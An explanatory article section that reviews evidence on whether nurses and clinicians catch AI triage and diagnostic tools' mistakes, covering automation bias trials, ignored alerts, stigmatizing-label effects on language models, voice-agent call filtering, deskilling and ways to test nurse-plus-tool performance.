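Most experiments on automation bias study other kinds of clinical work, where researchers can plant wrong advice without endangering anyone. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes one in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong.

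Training in AI doesn't prevent the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

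Physicians given error-free advice chose the right diagnosis in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those given the altered advice. The altered advice contained errors in only half of the second group's cases, so if the other half were unaffected, accuracy on the cases with errors was about 29 percentage points lower. NEJM Clinician reports that around 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice may have been larger.

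Both experiments compare wrong advice with right advice, which makes automation bias look worse than it is. Part of the gap is there because right advice helps people, and neither comparison shows how well they would have done with no advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) avoids this problem by having pathology experts give their own estimate before seeing the AI's. They judged whether tumour cells made up more or less than 25% of a tissue sample. In 560 judgements, the advice led them to abandon 38 correct answers and fix 29 wrong ones, so on this measure they would have done slightly better without it. Time pressure didn't make wrong reversals more common, but it seemed to make those errors larger.

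Other pathologists resisted wrong advice much better. In a crossover trial, in which the same doctors worked both with and without the tool, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) found only 12 cases of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer in 5,264 observations (0.2%). But the tool was wrong only 120 times, so about one in ten of its mistakes caused harm. A hospital can't assume that its nurses would do as well, because a pathologist can check the answer by looking at the slide again, while a triage nurse often has nothing further to check until the blood tests come back.

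The invented nurse who overlooks half of the critically ill patients the tool misses is therefore plausible but not proven. The decisive mistakes are also rarer in real triage than in these experiments. At the Kaiser Permanente rate of 31 critically ill patients per 1,000, a tool that missed 15% of them would miss one in every 215 patients. A nurse who sees 12 patients an hour would meet such a case about once in 18 hours of triage. The physicians in Pakistan met an error in every second case, so they had far more chances to become suspicious.

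### When the warning is right

The best-known trial of ignored warnings predates today's language models. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested software that monitored emergency calls in Copenhagen for signs of cardiac arrest. About 70% of the dispatchers were nurses. From September 2018 to the end of 2019, whenever the software detected a possible arrest, a computer randomly selected whether the dispatcher would see an alert.

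Dispatchers recognized 296 of 318 confirmed arrests with the alert (93.1%) and 304 of 336 without it (90.5%), a difference that could easily be chance. Across all the calls it processed, the software had a sensitivity of 85.0%, compared with 77.5% for the dispatchers, and it raised its alerts about 20 seconds before they recognized the arrest. Yet with an alert on the main screen, dispatchers still missed 22 of the 318 arrests (6.9%), slightly more than the 5% in the invented example.

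The dispatchers had some reason to be sceptical, since more than 80% of the alerts were false. But Blomberg and colleagues calculated that dispatchers would have recognized 54 more arrests if they had obeyed every alert in both groups. They would also have sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, about 28 for each extra arrest. That would have raised the number of such dispatches by 2.7%, which many people would consider worthwhile for a condition that kills in minutes.

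The trial was too small to show that the alerts were useless. It was designed to detect a ten-point improvement, but dispatchers in the comparison group already recognized 90.5% of the arrests, so the alerts could have added at most 9.5 points. The trial also included only calls that the software had flagged, so it tested only one of the two conditions and can't show whether dispatchers relaxed when the software gave no alert.

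Physicians still reject a lot of correct advice from newer systems. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, first alone and then with a language model's answer and the sources it cited. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 correct answers to incorrect ones.

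| | Physician followed the tool's answer or gave up their own | Physician held firm |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong at first, tool right (171 decisions) | 110 | 61 |
| Physician right at first, tool wrong (48 decisions) | 17 | 31 |

The 61 decisions in the first row are under-reliance, and the 17 in the second are automation bias. The other six spoiled answers came when the tool was right. In this study, rejecting correct advice led to more than three times as many wrong answers as accepting wrong advice did, mainly because the tool was right so often.

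Physicians were more likely to accept the tool's answer, right or wrong, when they thought at least one cited source supported it. They accepted correct advice 76.9% of the time in that case, compared with 34.0% when they thought no source supported it. When the tool was wrong, they kept their own correct answer only 34.8% of the time if they thought a source supported the tool, compared with 92.0% if they thought none did. Making a triage tool more persuasive could likewise lead nurses to dismiss fewer correct warnings but accept more false reassurances.

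Showing clinicians a tool's reasoning may not keep its bad recommendations from misleading them. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which deliberately biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of those recommendations didn't remove the effect.

### Mistakes that the nurse shares

Even a nurse who ignores the tool can miss the same patients it does. Suppose she still misses 20 of the 100 critically ill patients, but nine of them are among the 15 that the tool missed, because those patients had unusual symptoms. Nine patients would then remain in the slow queue instead of three, even without automation bias. How much a nurse adds therefore depends on whether she and the tool tend to miss different patients.

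A 2026 study in npj Digital Medicine by Jarrett and colleagues suggests one blind spot that they may share. *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) describes how the researchers took real emergency records from Stanford Medicine and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center and paired patients who looked equally sick on arrival, though only one in each pair later got worse. They asked several language models which patient should go first, then added a single detail to the summary of the patient who would get worse and asked again. In all, they ran 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of detail.

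With neutral summaries, the models picked the right patient much more often than chance. Describing that patient as a frequent visitor to the emergency department switched the choice to the wrong patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and this happened with every model and set of records. Mentioning a history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. Stigmatizing phrases caused these errors more often than neutral descriptions of the same history, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Adding the patient's race, language or insurance status did not consistently shift choices toward the wrong patient.

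A nurse could hardly notice such an error in a single patient. A nurse can catch a mistyped heart rate because it conflicts with the patient's condition. Here, both patients look about equally sick, so either order seems reasonable, and the nurse never sees the order the model would have given without the label. The nurse may also have read the same label. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial Intolerance* that stigmatizing language in clinical notes is known to skew clinicians' decisions, which is why they tested whether language models inherit the problem. A nurse who has heard that a man is "always in here" may find the tool's low level convincing because the label has biased the nurse too.

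A hospital can find this error more easily than the nurse can, because it can run the tool on past patients' records with and without the label. No one can run the same test on a nurse who already knows the patient. If the triage level changes, engineers can remove the label from the tool's inputs or reword it neutrally, though removing a psychiatric history altogether might hide important information, such as a recent overdose.

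The study doesn't show how often this happens in practice. The models chose between two patients instead of ranking a full waiting room, both hospitals were academic centres in the United States, and the results differed a lot between models. The study also involved no nurses, so it doesn't show how many of the wrong choices they would have reversed.

### Patients the nurse doesn't hear from

A nurse can't correct a mistake about a patient who never reaches her. In December 2026, Duke Cancer Institute announced plans to use an AI voice agent on its nurse triage line at all eight of its North Carolina locations. Hughes (2026), in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line*, reports that a pilot cut the share of calls that go directly to triage nurses by nearly two-thirds.

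In *AI Voice Agents Cut Nurse Triage Workload*, Yesil (2026) reports that the fall was from 75% to 26%. Ellipsis Health's agent, Sage, asks callers for basic information and filters out non-clinical requests, such as changing an appointment. Yesil reports a projected saving of 7,200 hours of triage staff time a year. That time could help patients, because a nurse who spends the morning rescheduling scans is slower to reach someone with severe side effects.

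But Yesil points out that fewer calls don't show that decisions are safer. A caller might ask to move Thursday's appointment because she has felt hot and shivery since last night. If she is having chemotherapy, even a low fever can be the first sign of a life-threatening infection. An agent that records only the request for a new appointment has made a triage decision, even if people call it scheduling.

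The pilot's figures imply that about 490 of every 1,000 calls no longer go directly to a nurse. If the agent failed to pass on an urgent symptom in 1% of those calls, about five patients would be missed. Even a call that reaches a nurse later may arrive as a summary with the important detail missing. Neither report gives a rate for such mistakes, so the real rate could be much lower or higher than 1%.

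Some patients get triage advice that no nurse reviews. Becker's Hospital Review's *Mount Sinai raises concerns over ChatGPT triage safety* summarizes a test that Mount Sinai researchers published in February 2026. They gave ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, 60 written scenarios in 960 variations and compared its advice with physicians' consensus. It did well with obvious emergencies such as strokes, but it under-triaged more than half of the cases that needed emergency care. In complicated cases, it often reassured users even after identifying dangerous symptoms. Sage is a different product, and OpenAI has since released newer models, so this result doesn't predict how Duke's agent will perform. But it shows that a system can catch textbook emergencies and miss less obvious ones, which callers are also most likely to mention in passing.

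### Loss of skill

Oversight could also weaken the longer a tool works well. A nurse who relies on it every day gets less practice at assessing patients without it, and a new nurse may never get much.

The clearest evidence of this comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, studied four Polish centres that had begun to use AI to spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations carried out without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% before the centres introduced the tool and in 22.4% afterwards. This was only a before-and-after comparison, and spotting a growth on a video is a narrower skill than triage, which involves talking to people as well as looking at them.

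In the mammography experiment, the very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, and they had presumably gained most of that experience by reading mammograms on their own. This is indirect evidence, but it suggests that nurses who learn triage with a tool's answer always on the screen may never gain the same kind of experience.

Nurses' own skill matters most when the software is down. During the Copenhagen trial, the software processed only three-quarters of the calls because of downtime. If years of assistance raised the hypothetical nurse's own miss rate from 20% to 30%, she would miss 30 of 100 critically ill patients on a night without the tool, ten more than before the hospital bought it. A department could reduce this risk by having nurses triage some patients before they see the tool's triage level, which would keep them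 in practice.

### Compared with what nurses miss now

Defenders of these tools can accept nearly all of this and still reply that nurses already miss many emergencies. *Reducing Mis-triage in Emergency Departments (RemEDy)*, the protocol for an AI triage project, cites mis-triage rates of 14.5% to 33% in current care. In the invented example, the nurse alone misses 20 critically ill patients, while the nurse and the tool together miss 11.75. A hospital that refused the tool because nurses sometimes defer to it would leave about eight more of these patients in the slow queue.

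This is the right comparison, since the present system also misses patients. But the claim that a tool and a nurse together miss fewer patients than the nurse did before is different from the claim that a tool is safe because a person makes the final decision. Supporting it requires figures for final decisions, which are scarce.

Ashour and El-Banna (2026), in the Journal of Medical Internet Research, reviewed 27 studies of AI and digital triage published up to the end of 2025. Four of them tested how well AI models could predict critical illness or deterioration among adults in emergency departments. Their pooled area under the curve was 0.874, which means a model would rank a patient who became critically ill above one who didn't about 87% of the time. In a new setting, the area under the curve could plausibly be from 0.80 to 0.92. Four studies compared AI-assisted models directly with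 an alternative, and the models scored higher in all of them, by 0.065 to 0.120.

That is good evidence that the models can rank patients. It doesn't show how many emergencies a department would miss at its chosen threshold, or which warnings its nurses would dismiss. Few studies had done external validation, which means testing a model on patients from outside the setting where it was developed. Many also reported too little about whether the predicted risks were accurate.

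Ashour and El-Banna estimate that AI-assisted triage could mean 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses per 10,000 visits, along with 45 to 120 more false alarms. If nurses missed 110 per 10,000, as the Kaiser Permanente figures imply, AI-assisted triage would prevent about a tenth to a third of those misses. But their estimates come from a model with assumed rates of illness and assumed thresholds, not from a count of actual patients.

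The evidence on actual harm is reassuring but limited. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* found under-triage rates from 2% (9 of 581 assessments) to 17.2% (151 of 877), and no study reported a serious adverse event attributed to AI triage. However, finding no serious harm in 581 assessments would still be compatible with a true rate of about one in 200, and a busy service would see 200 patients within days.

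The total number of missed patients can also fall while the number rises for one group. Suppose ten of the 100 critically ill patients are frequent visitors. Nurses alone miss three of those ten and 17 of the other 90. With the tool, they miss five of the ten and seven of the 90. The total falls from 20 to 12, but frequent visitors are worse off. A hospital could reasonably keep the tool while it fixed this, but it would need to count frequent visitors separately to find the problem.

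The defenders' reply also doesn't show that the tool is safe because of the nurse. *AI Consilium* describes trials, including one from 2026 by Everett and colleagues, in which physicians working with AI did better than physicians with conventional resources, but not necessarily better than the AI alone. Those physicians were solving written cases and had no patient to look at, so triage nurses may well add more. At Yale New Haven, some nurses outperformed the tool and others did worse, so a hospital has to find out how much its own nurses add.

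### Testing the nurse and the tool together

The quickest way to test whether nurses catch a tool's mistakes is to plant errors in its advice. Trials with physicians have shown that this is practical. One included 44 physicians in Pakistan. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* included 72 and tested prompts meant to make them check ChatGPT-5.1's advice more carefully. A hospital shouldn't give nurses false advice about real patients, but it can build a practice queue from past cases with known outcomes.

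The test queue should consist mostly of ordinary patients, with a few emergencies that the tool missed and a few that it caught. Some nurses would see each case with the tool's triage level and others would see it without. For the emergencies the tool missed, the difference in the two groups' miss rates measures how much the tool's low rating misleads nurses. The emergencies it caught show how often nurses reject correct warnings. If the low rating raised nurses' miss rate from 20% to 50%, about 40 judgements with the tool's level and 40 without it would usually be enough to detect the increase. Nurses who know they are being tested will probably be more alert than at the end of a night shift, so the true effect could be larger.

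Hospitals should already review a random sample of unflagged patients to measure the tool's sensitivity. The same review also tests oversight in real triage if the reviewers record the nurse's final level. A nurse with independent judgement should have moved up about 12 of every 15 emergencies that the tool missed. If she moved up only seven or eight, the tool's reassurance may be affecting her, or she and the tool may tend to miss the same kinds of cases. The practice queue can help to distinguish these explanations.

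For a voice agent, reviewers would have to listen to recordings of calls that never reached a nurse. If they heard 300 randomly chosen calls and found no missed symptom, the true share of such calls with a missed symptom would probably be below 1%. Reviewing 300 calls a month at five minutes each would take 300 hours a year, about 4% of the time Duke's agent is projected to save.

Only a trial with a comparison group can show whether patients are better off. To detect a fall in missed emergencies from 20% to 11.75%, researchers would need about 300 critically ill patients in each group, or roughly 10,000 visits at the Kaiser Permanente rate. Randomizing whole departments, which avoids having patients from both groups in the same queue, would require more patients. Deaths are much harder to study because most patients survive whatever their triage level. If 1% of patients normally died, detecting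 a fall to 0.9% would take about 150,000 visits in each group, even if patients were randomized individually. The whole Yale New Haven study, with 174,648 visits, would not have been large enough.
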